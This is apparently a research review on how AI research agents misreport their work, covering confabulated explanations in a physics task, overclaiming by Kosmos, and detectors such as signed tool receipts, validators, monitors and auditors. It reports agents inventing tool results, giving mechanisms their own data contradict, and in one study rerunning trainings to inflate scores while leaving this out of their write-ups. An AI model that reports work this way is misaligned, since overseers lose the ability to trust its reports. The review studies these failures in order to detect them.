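In psychology, a confabulation is a false account that a person gives sincerely. A patient with severe memory loss might fill a gap in his memory by describing a morning at the office when he spent it in a hospital bed. Similarly, a language model asked why a compound scored well can give a plausible reason even if its results contain none, and the reader can't tell from the wording whether the reason came from the results. Sincerity is harder to attribute to a model, because it requires belief, and a report doesn't show what the model believed, if anything.

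The error takes three forms. An agent may state its own inference as if a tool had returned it, as in "docking showed a hydrogen bond". It may give a mechanism that its own data contradict. Or it may draw a conclusion wider than the conditions it tested, for example by docking a compound against one protein and calling it a strong binder of the protein family. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) warns of this third form in mathematics, where research agents can too easily present a finite certificate, such as a computer check of particular cases, as if it established a theorem.

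### A physics task with a known answer

In *Position*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents the same particle physics problem 28 times. In a simulation, a muon or an electron gives off light as it passes 10 to 25 metres from a light detector in ice, and the simulation records when each photon arrives. The agent had to find out whether these arrival times reveal which particle passed.

One good answer is to measure how much of the light arrives almost at once. For a time window W, the early fraction is

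f(W) = (photons that arrive less than W after the first one) / (all photons in the event)

With a window of 1 nanosecond, this fraction is larger for muons. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the detector receives a sharp burst of light from a short stretch of its path. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. At 25 metres the detector catches only about four photons per event, which is too few to get a reliable answer from a single run of 50 events.

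The standard deviation of the arrival times, a tempting alternative, is larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres but about equal for the two particles at 10 metres.

Eulig used four prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 ran each one five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran each one once. The last two columns count the episodes that Eulig classed as "correct answer, wrong mechanism":

| Prompt | What the agent received | Opus 4.6 | Gemini models |
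|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question and a free choice of distances | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | The question, three fixed distances and five mandatory steps, including one to challenge its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Both measures to compare, with partly false background information | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
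| All | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

An episode belonged in this class if, in its final report, the agent defended a measure with physics that its own data contradicted, or made a general claim based on only one or two distances. The answer also had to be correct in the limited sense that Eulig could reproduce the claimed result by re-running the agent's method on the same data, at the distances the agent had offered as evidence. An agent that did not explain its measure could not make this error.

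The three Opus agents that gave this explanation under prompt A all made the same mistake: they measured the fraction of photons arriving in the first 20–25% of each event's own duration rather than in a fixed window. Electron events contain far more photons than muon events (a median of 114 against 14), so they are more likely to include a few late ones. If one photon arrives 100 nanoseconds after the first, the first quarter of the event lasts 25 nanoseconds and includes all of an initial 10-nanosecond burst. At 10 metres the agents got 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and they concluded that electron light has the sharper leading edge. With the fixed 1-nanosecond window, the same events give 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, which shows that muon light has the sharper leading edge.

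All three agents noticed that their measure weakened with distance, and they correctly limited their claims to the distances where it worked. However, they were wrong about why it worked there.

The zero for Opus under prompt B does not show that the five steps taught the agents to explain correctly. The steps may just have stopped them from explaining anything. Four of the five agents gave up on arrival times, three of them to count photons instead, and offered no mechanism for their final choice. Both Gemini models gave explanations under the same prompt, and their own data contradicted both explanations.

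### Episode 19

The background section of Prompt D contained a planted false claim that a larger fraction of the light should come early for electrons than for muons, because an electron's particle shower is compact. All five Opus agents computed the early fraction, found that it was higher for muons, and stated that the background section was wrong.

The agent in episode 19 then chose the standard deviation as the best measure anyway. Its own results contradict the three claims it made in defence of this choice:

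| Claim in the agent's report | The agent's own results |
|---|---|
| The geometry of the muon's track spreads its light over 10–15 nanoseconds | At 10 metres the standard deviation was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons |
| The early fraction does not reliably favour the same particle | It was higher for muons at 10 metres (0.365 against 0.170), 20 metres (0.365 against 0.200) and 25 metres (0.363 against 0.338) |
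| The standard deviation separates the particles at every distance | It separated them at 20 and 25 metres but barely at 10 |

The near-tie between the particles at 10 metres is the strongest evidence against the agent's explanation. If the track's geometry caused the spread, the difference between them should be largest close to the detector. Eulig's pooled data suggest that late photons are the cause instead. Removing the latest 5% of photons from each muon event cut the standard deviation at 10 metres from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds, so those few photons produce most of the spread. Many of them come from electrons that the muon knocks loose along its way.

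The agent's doubts about the early fraction were more reasonable than they appear from the table. At 25 metres, the gap between 0.363 and 0.338 could easily be due to chance, and the early fraction was not higher for muons in 11 of 26 runs. The agent would have been right to call the measure unreliable at that distance, but it used the doubt to dismiss a measure that had worked clearly at the other two distances.

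The prompt also supplied much of the faulty explanation. Its background section attributed the muons' larger spread to "the range of distances from which track photons originate". The agent rejected the background's claim about early light but kept its claim about spread and the reason for it, adding only the figure of 10–15 nanoseconds. It therefore invented only part of the explanation in episode 19 and failed to question the part it had received. Prompt D also required a physics explanation for the chosen measure and did not mention that the agent could report the cause as unclear.

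Eulig concludes that honesty in response to evidence is local. An agent can revise one belief when its data contradict it, then a few paragraphs later defend another that the same data contradict. The agent in episode 19 would have passed a test that only plants a false belief and checks whether the agent rejects it.

### Two checks on a mechanism

Eulig proposes two ways to catch such explanations. One is the regime-shift check, which uses the explanation to predict the result in a condition that the agent did not use to justify it, then compares the prediction with data. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued under prompt B that electron showers spread their light more than muons do at every distance, which predicts a larger standard deviation for electrons at 20 metres. The agent's own run gave 9.10 nanoseconds for electrons and 10.25 for muons, so the prediction fails and a person should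 review the claim. The check needs the agent's claim and trustworthy data from one other condition, but nobody has to know the right answer.

The recomputation check requires a measure already known to be sound, which is calculated from the agent's own data and compared with the agent's explanation. Recomputing with the 1-nanosecond window exposed the unsupported explanations of the three agents under prompt A. The check can be used when replicating known physics, but usually not when exploring a new question, because nobody has yet established which measure is sound.

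The regime-shift check caught four of the seven cases and the recomputation caught the other three. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven doesn't show how many new cases they would catch. Neither check can confirm an explanation, since a wrong mechanism may predict correctly in every condition tested.

The regime-shift check can also flag a claim because of noise. Under prompt D, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the standard deviation a robust indicator, although in its run at 25 metres electrons had the larger spread, at 8.89 nanoseconds against 8.04 for muons. The check flags this claim, but when Eulig pooled the data from many runs, muons had the larger spread at 25 metres. The agent therefore had the direction right, and chance had reversed it in a single run. Eulig still faults the explanation because it ignores how strongly the measure fluctuates when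 few photons arrive. The check needs enough data from the new condition to tell a failed prediction from an unlucky sample.

The study shows that the error occurs, but Eulig does not claim to show how often. It covers one physics task, with five episodes per prompt for the main model and one for each of the others. The Gemini models also ran in different software, which may account for some of the difference between them and Opus. Eulig classified the episodes alone, after they had run, though anyone can recompute the numbers from the published data. Nobody verified that the reasoning in each final report was what led the agent to its choice.

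### Accuracy by kind of statement

Larger research agents also do worse at interpretation than at analysis. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, runs for up to 12 hours on a dataset, alternating between analysing it and reading papers, and then writes several reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and had scientists try to reproduce them or find support in the literature. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

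| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis that interprets the results | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

The test included only 19 synthesis statements, so the true accuracy for that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The scientists could first answer "unsure", but if a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. Some interpretations may therefore have been easier to judge in the test than in the original report. Kosmos's developers suggest that it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and evaluators noted that it makes overly strong claims.

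In one of the showcased discoveries, Kosmos drew too strong a conclusion from good estimates. It analysed brain chemistry in mice whose bodies had cooled into a state like torpor. For the 15 most affected substances, its estimates agreed almost perfectly with those of the researchers who had collected the data. It concluded that the brain was recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and ruled out the production of new ones as the cause. But the data contained only the amounts present at one moment, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that such data can't establish how active a production pathway is. The recycling explanation may well be true, but Kosmos should not have ruled out the alternative.

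In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation by checking whether randomly chosen genes would have done as well. One was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that protects against cancer. Data from four cell lines showed a weak correlation in the opposite direction (−0.40), and 75.6% of 10,000 random five-gene sets produced a correlation at least as strong. The proposed link sounds reasonable given known biology, and Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that Kosmos used that biology to build a convincing story around noise.

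A second hypothesis was a 12-gene signature for predicting the return of prostate cancer. It ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random signatures, but its effect size was unremarkable. In the third case, Kosmos had named two genes as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, which only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched.

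Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, but their test used the same data as Kosmos. If Kosmos had scanned thousands of genes before settling on CDO1, it could have found a result this strong by chance. A new dataset would be a better test of the claim.

### Choosing the best of many runs

The same problem of selection appears in machine-learning research, where an agent can repeat an experiment until it gets a good score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way to train a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with one published by human researchers that the agents had never seen. After adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method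 brought no real improvement.

Both agents reported inflated results. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. If such a method equals the baseline on average, but its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the baseline on average. That score would pass a provenance check, because it came from a real run of the right method, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the method caused the gain.

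Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some of the scores, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods they drew on. Owen and Bye note that neither write-up contained direct untruths. Both misled by omission, so a checker who verified each sentence separately could have approved all of them.

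These cases are poor examples of confabulation in the psychological sense, because both agents had recognised in their working notes that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whichever it was, readers of the write-up need the agent to report how many runs it made and what each one scored.

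### Claims that drift from their evidence

A conclusion can also lose its support as a project changes. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "claim drift" for an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and the sources, code or experiments behind it. In one example, an agent proposes an addition to an existing model but builds a replacement for it while programming. If the report then credits the score to the addition, the claim is unsupported because the experiment, though real, tested the replacement. A report can also credit one component with a gain that was measured only for the whole system.

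Wang and colleagues built a research system, XCIENTIST, that keeps records linking each claim to its evidence. They compared it with three other systems on three computing tasks, checking on each task whether claims matched their cited sources, whether the code matched the described method, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. XCIENTIST's drift rates in these nine checks ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, lower than those of every other system.

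Those rates are easy to misread, because they count claims that the auditors could not verify along with confirmed mismatches. Adding up the published counts separates the two:

| System | Records checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable at first | Confirmed mismatches after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) |
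| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) |

At first, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches but differed greatly in missing records. GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable records. It found support for most of them, but it also found many more mismatches in the other systems than in XCIENTIST. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of a false claim.

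Only one of the three checks, whether the experiments support the conclusion, deals directly with confabulated interpretation. On that check, the first audit confirmed 1 mismatch in 137 records for XCIENTIST and 6 in 171 for the other systems combined. XCIENTIST's developers ran the audit, and each system made its own claims, so a system that claimed less had fewer chances of a mismatch.

### Why the trace does not settle the question

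Someone can check a reported score by looking up the entry that should contain it. An explanation has no such entry, so a checker must first decide what it predicts and then compare that prediction with the data. Competent checkers can disagree about what an explanation predicts.

In episode 19, Eulig compared the claimed spread of 10–15 nanoseconds with a standard deviation of 6.73 and found them incompatible. A physicist who took "spread" to mean the full range of arrival times would see no contradiction, because times distributed evenly over 15 nanoseconds have a standard deviation of only 4.3. The near-tie between muons and electrons would still count against the explanation, but that is a different argument.

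The three cases under prompt A depend even more on how the wording is read. The agents wrote that electrons concentrate their photons in the leading edge. This was accurate at 10 metres if "leading edge" means the first part of each event's duration, which is what the agents measured, but it is false if the term means the first nanosecond or so. Under Eulig's rule, such statements count as claims about the underlying physics. That is reasonable for a report on how to identify particles, but a more lenient reader could call them badly named measurements.

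People can also disagree about how far a conclusion extends. In Wang and colleagues' study, people reviewed 20 of the automatic verdicts and changed six. They changed five because they had recovered additional records. In the sixth, a reviewer decided that a claim stayed within the scope of its cited source after all. The reviewers had more evidence than the automatic audit, so these changes don't measure how often experts disagree.

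Eulig points out that verifier models and debates between models can approve an argument that is coherent but wrong, because they assess the reasoning as the agent states it. They should help most when combined with a test against data.

### Remedies

An agent can label each statement about its results as something a tool returned, something it calculated from tool outputs, or something it inferred. The docking agent could write that A scored −9.1 and that a hydrogen bond might contribute, but that the program did not report contacts. XCIENTIST stores the original passage from each source with the conditions under which the finding held, so an auditor can separate what earlier work established from what the agent added. Labels show the reader which statements need an argument and which can simply be looked up, though a labeled inference can still be wrong. The instructions should also allow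 "cause unknown" as an answer, which prompt D did not.

A report should state the range tested, including the distances, datasets or proteins and the number of runs. In XCIENTIST's study of memory for language-model agents, a score for answer quality rose from 0.306 to 0.391. The study lacked tests with some of the components removed, so the results supported a conclusion about the whole system but not about any one component. In another task, the average rank of XCIENTIST's method across three physics benchmarks improved, but a claim based on that rank would have hidden the method's error of 0.151 on one benchmark, compared with 0.007 for an existing method.

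Stating the range would not have helped the agents under prompt A, because their limits were accurate but their explanation was false. Detecting a false explanation requires testing the mechanism in a new condition, and the simplest way is often to remove the supposed cause. XCIENTIST had added a filter to a traffic-forecasting model to keep out information the model already had. Removing the filter changed the average error by only 0.0019, so the system replaced the filter instead of crediting it with the result.

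The chemist's agent could test the hydrogen bond the same way, by docking a version of A without the group that forms it. If the score hardly changed, the bond would not explain the score. If the score got worse, the bond would still be only a possible explanation, because removing the group could also have changed how the molecule fits the pocket.

Such tests take time, and someone first has to notice which claims need them. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) gives scientists a separate audit agent that can search a project's complete record, reproduce analyses and run new ones from an earlier stage. In one experiment, the researchers inserted errors into the research. The proportion of findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high among people who could question the audit agent as among people who had only the paper and the code. An error inserted on purpose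 may be easier to find than an explanation like the one that the agent in episode 19 built from a plausible piece of background physics.

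## How one detector performs across the types of error

If the types of error need separate detectors, any single detector should do well on some types and badly on others. Researchers have tested most detectors on only one type, but they have tested a few on several types at once.

### Signed tool receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS, in which the harness makes a receipt for every tool call. The model requests the call, but the harness runs it, writes the receipt and signs it with a secret key that the model never sees. A receipt contains:

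- an identifier, the tool's name, the time of the call and its duration
- a hash of the input and a hash of the output (a hash is a short code that changes if the data change)
- the number of results
- selected facts from the output, such as a sender's name or a price

The signature is a code that the harness calculates from the key, the identifier, the tool's name, the time and the two hashes. A model without the key cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that never ran. Basu writes that changing the number of results would also invalidate a receipt, but the published signature formula includes neither that number nor the selected facts. A careful checker would recalculate both from the raw output, whose hash the signature covers.

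The model receives the raw output and the receipt's identifier. A prompt asks it to label each claim in its answer with the receipt it relies on and the kind of source. A program then checks the claim according to its label:

- **Direct tool output.** The program finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded number of results and facts.
- **Nothing found.** The receipt must show zero results.
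- **Outside source.** The harness must have fetched the web page.
- **Inference.** The facts that the inference starts from must appear on a receipt.

In the docking example, the program would find no receipt for C, and B's reported −4.7 would conflict with the −7.4 on its receipt. The hydrogen bond would pass if the agent labelled it as an inference from A's docking run, because that run exists. The wrong ranking would also pass. Basu says that NabaOS does not check whether the agent reasons correctly from its evidence. The chemist would at least see from the label that the bond was an inference.

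### Detection rates by type

Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an inserted error, with 200 responses for each of six kinds. The table compares the receipts with a small classifier that sees only features of the response's text:

| Inserted error | Closest type of reporting error | Caught by receipts | Caught by text classifier |
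|---|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | Never-run action | 94.2% | 65% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | Misread output | 91.3% | 60% |
| A wrong value for a field | Altered number | 89.1% | 68% |
| A wrong number of results | Altered number | 87.6% | 71% |
| An inference presented as tool output | Confabulated interpretation | 82.3% | 72% |
| A web page that the agent never fetched | Never-run action | 78.4% | 58% |

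The receipts raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses, compared with 10% for the classifier, and did better on every kind of error. This doesn't show that one detector is enough, because NabaOS is several detectors that share a set of records. It looks up calls, compares values and fetches web pages again, and these operations fail for different reasons. Fetching a page, for example, can fail because the site blocks the request or the page has changed.

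The check for inferences depends partly on the model's own labels. If the model labels an inference as tool output, the program falls back on a rougher comparison with the receipt. A model that always mislabelled its inferences could therefore get many of them past the check. Models followed the labelling instruction in about 85–92% of responses, and the system treats the other responses as having no evidence.

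Real errors may be harder to catch than inserted ones. To create a never-run action, Basu added a reference to a call identifier that did not exist, which gave the program a specific identifier to look up. An agent that never submitted compound C would probably write that C scored −8.2 without citing a call identifier. None of the six kinds of inserted error is a failed-call fabrication.

Small differences between the rates deserve little weight. Each kind of error had 200 responses, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates. That average is 87%, but Basu reports an overall rate of 91%. None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of responses, either.

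### Receipts for failed calls and finished answers

A receipt can also help separate a never-run action from a failed-call fabrication. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a program, running separately from the agent, that signs every tool call and response. Its receipts distinguish a call that the software rejected before running from one that ran and failed. If an agent claims to have changed something, for example by sending an email, the system looks for a matching receipt from the same turn before the user sees the reply. *Epistemic Guard* also says that the NabaOS runtime does not compare an agent's text with its receipts. This contradicts Basu's account, so it is worth testing this comparison before relying on NabaOS.

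*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) uses receipts to decide whether an agent may finish. Someone first lists the claims that the answer must contain. Each claim has to cite a successful call about the right entity, attribute and date, and a program repeats any calculation to check the result. This rule would stop an agent from giving A's score as B's, because A's receipt is for a different compound. The rule covers only claims on the list, so it would not test a hydrogen bond that the agent mentioned in passing.

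### Checking a run against the right answer

Where the right answer is known, a program can check the whole run. Gurram did this for the simulated tasks. Most of their tools always return the same output for the same input, so a program called the validator can work out the right calls and values from the user's question. It then checks four things:

1. **Tools.** The harness ran every required call.
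2. **Parameters.** The calls used the right values, such as the right city.
3. **State.** If the task was to change something, the right changes took place and no others.
4. **Answer.** The answer contains every required value, and its temperatures, dates, prices and similar details agree with the correct tool output.

A run passes only if it meets all four conditions. The validator also labels each failed run, but its "fabricated" label combines never-run actions, where the agent reports results without making any call, with some failed-call fabrications, where the agent attempts a change and wrongly reports that it succeeded. The validator doesn't assess explanations.

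Gurram compared the validator with language-model judges on 1,085 pairs of runs. One run of each pair contained a swapped argument, such as Manchester for London. The swap raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5% when measured by the validator, but only from 67.2% to 69.7% when measured by a panel of three judges. The judges had the agent's answer and a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but no tool outputs, and without those a temperature from the wrong city looks as plausible as one from the right city.

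People with the same limited information made similar mistakes. Three annotators labelled 100 runs, and the validator disagreed with their majority verdict on 18 of the 85 it could check. Gurram compared those 18 with the correct tool outputs and found that the validator was right in 16, the annotators were right in none, and two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running a tool. The comparison therefore shows the value of tool outputs more than any general advantage of programs over models.

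A judge that can see the tool calls has a much better chance of detecting actions that were never run. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), such a judge could generally identify cases where an agent claimed success without doing the task. For example, one agent sent a new employee a welcome email that said the staff handbook was attached, and the judge detected that the tool call contained no attachment.

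The validator can only be as accurate as the list of correct calls it checks against. Gurram found that the stored list contradicted the user's question in 360 of 945 tasks (38%), and therefore derived the correct calls from the questions instead. For most real work, such as an open research problem, nobody could write such a list in advance.

### A monitor that withholds answers

Gurram also built a monitor that needs no answer key. It reads the trace and withholds the agent's answer if the agent has made at least two failed or invalid tool calls, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool output.

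On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor reduced the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. But it did so mainly by withholding a third of all answers. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%. The two rules performed very differently:

| Reason for withholding the answer | Answers withheld | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second failed or invalid call | 139 | 85% |
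| Number found in no tool output | 62 | 24% |

Without the monitor, 56% of answers were wrong, so the number rule mostly withheld good answers. One reason is that it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers.

These figures rely on Gurram's crude word-matching grader. When Gurram graded the runs with the validator, the monitor as a whole looked worse than chance. Of the 186 answers it withheld, 100 were wrong, while a random choice of 186 answers would be expected to include about 130 wrong ones. Part of this gap may come from variation between runs.

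The monitor could not detect a result that the agent reported without calling a tool, because there was no output to compare it with. It also missed wrong arguments. The failed-call rule applied in 3.2% of runs with a replaced argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one, because replacing London with Manchester, for example, does not make a call more likely to fail.

### Audits with and without the records

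Someone reviewing a research paper by an agent may have only the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much an auditor gains from the logs and code. They collected projects from two automated research systems and assembled 200 for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each project had the flaw:

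| Flaw | Flawed projects flagged, paper alone | Flawed projects flagged, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, paper alone | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing favourable benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best result | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

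Overall accuracy rose from 51.4%, about chance, to 74.0%. The gain was large for selective reporting, which is hard to detect from a paper but visible in logs of every run. The other flaws are mostly faults in the research itself and become reporting errors only if the paper hides or misdescribes them.

Some of the gain may come from how Luo and colleagues built the test. Projects with leaked test data were rare, so the researchers inserted the leak into the code and changed the logs to match. If the paper contained no sign of the leak, an auditor who read only the paper could not have found it.

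Even with full records, the auditor flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a given flaw, only about 22% of the flags would be correct. This makes the auditor more useful for choosing which projects a person should read than for rejecting papers.

Queen and colleagues tested a stronger auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on claims from DiscoveryAgent, the automated research system they built. They took 50 claims from its final report and falsified 25, repeating this with five different selections. They made eight kinds of change, including altered numbers, exaggerated effects, misdescribed methods and missing caveats. They scored the auditor with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the auditor flags most of the false claims and few of the true ones. The auditor scored 0.965 when it had the research records and 0.268 when it had only the report.

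The lower score of 0.268 mainly shows that the auditor flagged few claims, and doesn't mean that it guessed badly. Queen and colleagues gave no credit for the verdict "uncertain", which is often the most reasonable one when the records are missing. An auditor that flagged every claim would have scored 0.67.

The organisation of the records also mattered. Auditors did worse on the records of two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent. In a Kosmos report, a figure for data coverage was changed from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits detected the change, because the main summary pointed to another file for the true value. The coding agent's report lacked a caveat that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. None of the three audits detected this omission, because the evidence was spread over several experiments.

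Reviewers found few of the inserted errors, even with help from an audit agent. In the human study by Queen and colleagues, reviewers with the agent found an average of 3.5 of the 36 errors in up to an hour, compared with 0.25 for those without it. Each group had only four people. The group without the agent could not use AI tools, so the study does not separate the benefit of the records from the benefit of the AI.

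### False results that agree with every file

A report can agree with all the available files and still be false if the files are wrong too. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this case in a preregistered study, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Dong took 74 correct scientific programs, each with a log, a results file and a short report, and made a faulty copy of each set.

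In 49 of the copies, the report, results file and log did not match. The faults included swapped digits and a value from a different test case. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value into all three files. Two detectors then examined the files. One was a program that checks each number against the source cited for it in the report, and the other was a language model that read each set of files four times.

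The program flagged all 49 inconsistent copies, none of the 25 consistent ones and none of the correct originals. The model flagged 23 of the 25 consistent copies, usually by working out the result from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Of those 23 flags, 21 were sound and two rested on wrong calculations. The model's results on the inconsistent copies don't show what it could detect alone, because its prompt included the program's findings.

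Running the code again caught 70 of the 74 faulty copies. It missed the other four because the true result was so close to zero that the change fell within the permitted error. Dong did not test signed receipts, but they should also expose a false log, since the harness would have recorded a hash of the program's real output.

The model also flagged 12 of the 74 originals. Dong read these flags and found that eight were correct. For example, some reports said that the program had taken its inputs from a particular file, when the inputs were in the call itself. Dong had written this false statement about the procedure without noticing. The other four flags were false alarms.

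An experiment with data tables shows why unit errors need a different check from copying errors. Dong inserted faults into 140 tables. A program that applied rules from the tables' documentation flagged 92, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The model caught some mixed units that the program missed, because it detected values that made no physical sense. However, it flagged none of the 40 tables with duplicated rows or shuffled values, while the program caught all the duplicates.

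### Detectors and remedies by type

These audits weaken the claim that each type of error needs its own detector. Given well-organised records, GPT-5.6 Sol caught nearly all of eight kinds of false claim, but each of those claims contradicted something in the records. A false answer can agree with the records when a tool's wording is misleading, and the verifier models in Jeffries's study accepted every such answer until they saw the complete wording. An explanation may also contradict nothing in the records until someone works out what it predicts.

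The claim holds up better for simple programs. Each one compares the report with a particular kind of evidence, such as a list of calls or a stored value, and misses any error that agrees with that evidence.

The table shows how the main detectors and remedies perform on each type of error. The figures come from different tests, many of them with inserted errors, so they can't be used to rank the methods. "By design" means the method should work but has no measured rate here. A dash means none of the named studies tested that method on that type of error.

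| Method | Never-run action | Failed-call fabrication | Misread output | Altered or misattributed number | Confabulated interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectors** | | | | | |
| Basu's receipts | Catch 94% of false calls | – | Catch 91% of false "nothing found" claims | Catch 88–89% of altered values; misattribution not tested | Catch 82% of inferences presented as tool output; miss faulty reasoning |
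| Gurram's validator | Catches | Catches false claims of a completed change | Catches if the answer contains a wrong value | Catches wrong values | Misses |
| Gurram's monitor | Misses if the agent made no call | By design, withholds answers after two failed calls | – | Number rule: 24% of withheld answers were wrong | – |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues' value search | – | – | – | Misses 94% of unsupported numbers | – |
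| Alfaqeeh and colleagues' value and context program | – | – | – | Leaves uncertified 87% of unsupported numbers, but also 51% of traceable ones | – |
| Dong's number-to-source check | – | – | – | Catches 49 of 49 inconsistent reports; misses 25 of 25 if the log is also wrong | – |
| Language model with full records | Generally catches | – | Misses if the tool's wording misleads | Catches most; misses some in badly organised records | Catches many exaggerated claims; can miss a missing caveat |
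| Eulig's regime-shift check | – | – | – | – | Caught 4 of 7 known cases |
| **Remedies** | | | | | |
| Stopping the model after each tool request | By design, prevents skipped requests; no help if the model made none | – | – | – | – |
| Status line from *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | – | Cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% | – | – | – |
| Jeffries's complete tool outputs | – | – | Cut unsupported claims by 62–92 points for three of four defects | – | – |
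| Inserting stored values | – | – | – | By design, prevents retyping errors; misattribution not tested | – |
| Receipt rule from *When May an Agent Stop?* | By design, rejects claims without a call | By design, rejects claims from failed calls | – | By design, rejects values from the wrong entity | – |

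## How to assign an error to its type, and whether the types share one cause

A reader with a false claim and the agent's trace can look for the type of error by asking five questions, in the order the agent did the work. The first "no" gives the type.

| Question | Where to look | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the action run? | The harness's record of executed calls | Never-run action |
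| 2. Did it return something usable? | The tool output | Failed-call fabrication |
| 3. Did the agent's first statement about the output match it? | The text the model wrote straight after the output | Misread output |
| 4. Does the reported number match the record for that quantity? | The output or result file for that run | Altered number (misattributed if the value belongs to another result) |
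| 5. Does the conclusion follow from the results? | The results, and a test of what the explanation predicts | Confabulated interpretation |

The questions apply to one claim at a time, since a single report can contain several types of error. Their order matters because if a claim fails an early question, the later ones no longer apply. If the docking program never ran on compound C, for example, the agent had no output to misread. Gurram's validator also follows an order, labeling each failed run by the first rule that fits, starting with fabricated results and ending with wrong values in the answer.

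A single label can hide a second fault, so it helps to ask the questions again after a repair. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) tested how errors in a trace depend on each other. They rewrote a faulty step in a recorded run, left every tool output unchanged, and let the model continue from there. Some repairs made later errors less common. For example, correcting badly formatted text reduced later failures to handle the context.

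An early mistake does not count if the agent corrects it before reporting. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, build this into a formula. They assign each failed run one responsible step, the earliest one whose correction would turn the wrong final answer into the right one:

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τₜ) = y* }

Here y(τ) is the answer the run gave, y* is the correct answer, and y(τₜ) is the answer the agent gives if someone corrects step t and the run continues from there. When two independent errors each spoil the answer, there may be no single step whose correction makes the answer correct, because correcting one error leaves the other. Asking about each claim separately avoids that problem.

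If all five answers are "yes" and the claim is still false, the report is faithful to its trace and the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in the tool or the wording of its output.

### A real number on the wrong result

Suppose a paper gives 0.9992 as the fidelity of a new method when that was the baseline's value. Both experiments ran and returned results, so the first two answers are "yes". The paper would contain the same sentence whether the agent misread the output or made the error while writing, so the third answer depends on what the agent wrote when the results came back. If its notes credit 0.9992 to the new method, it misread the output, and clearer labels in the result files might have prevented the error. If the notes are correct, the error happened in the writing, and inserting the stored row into the paper would be a better remedy.

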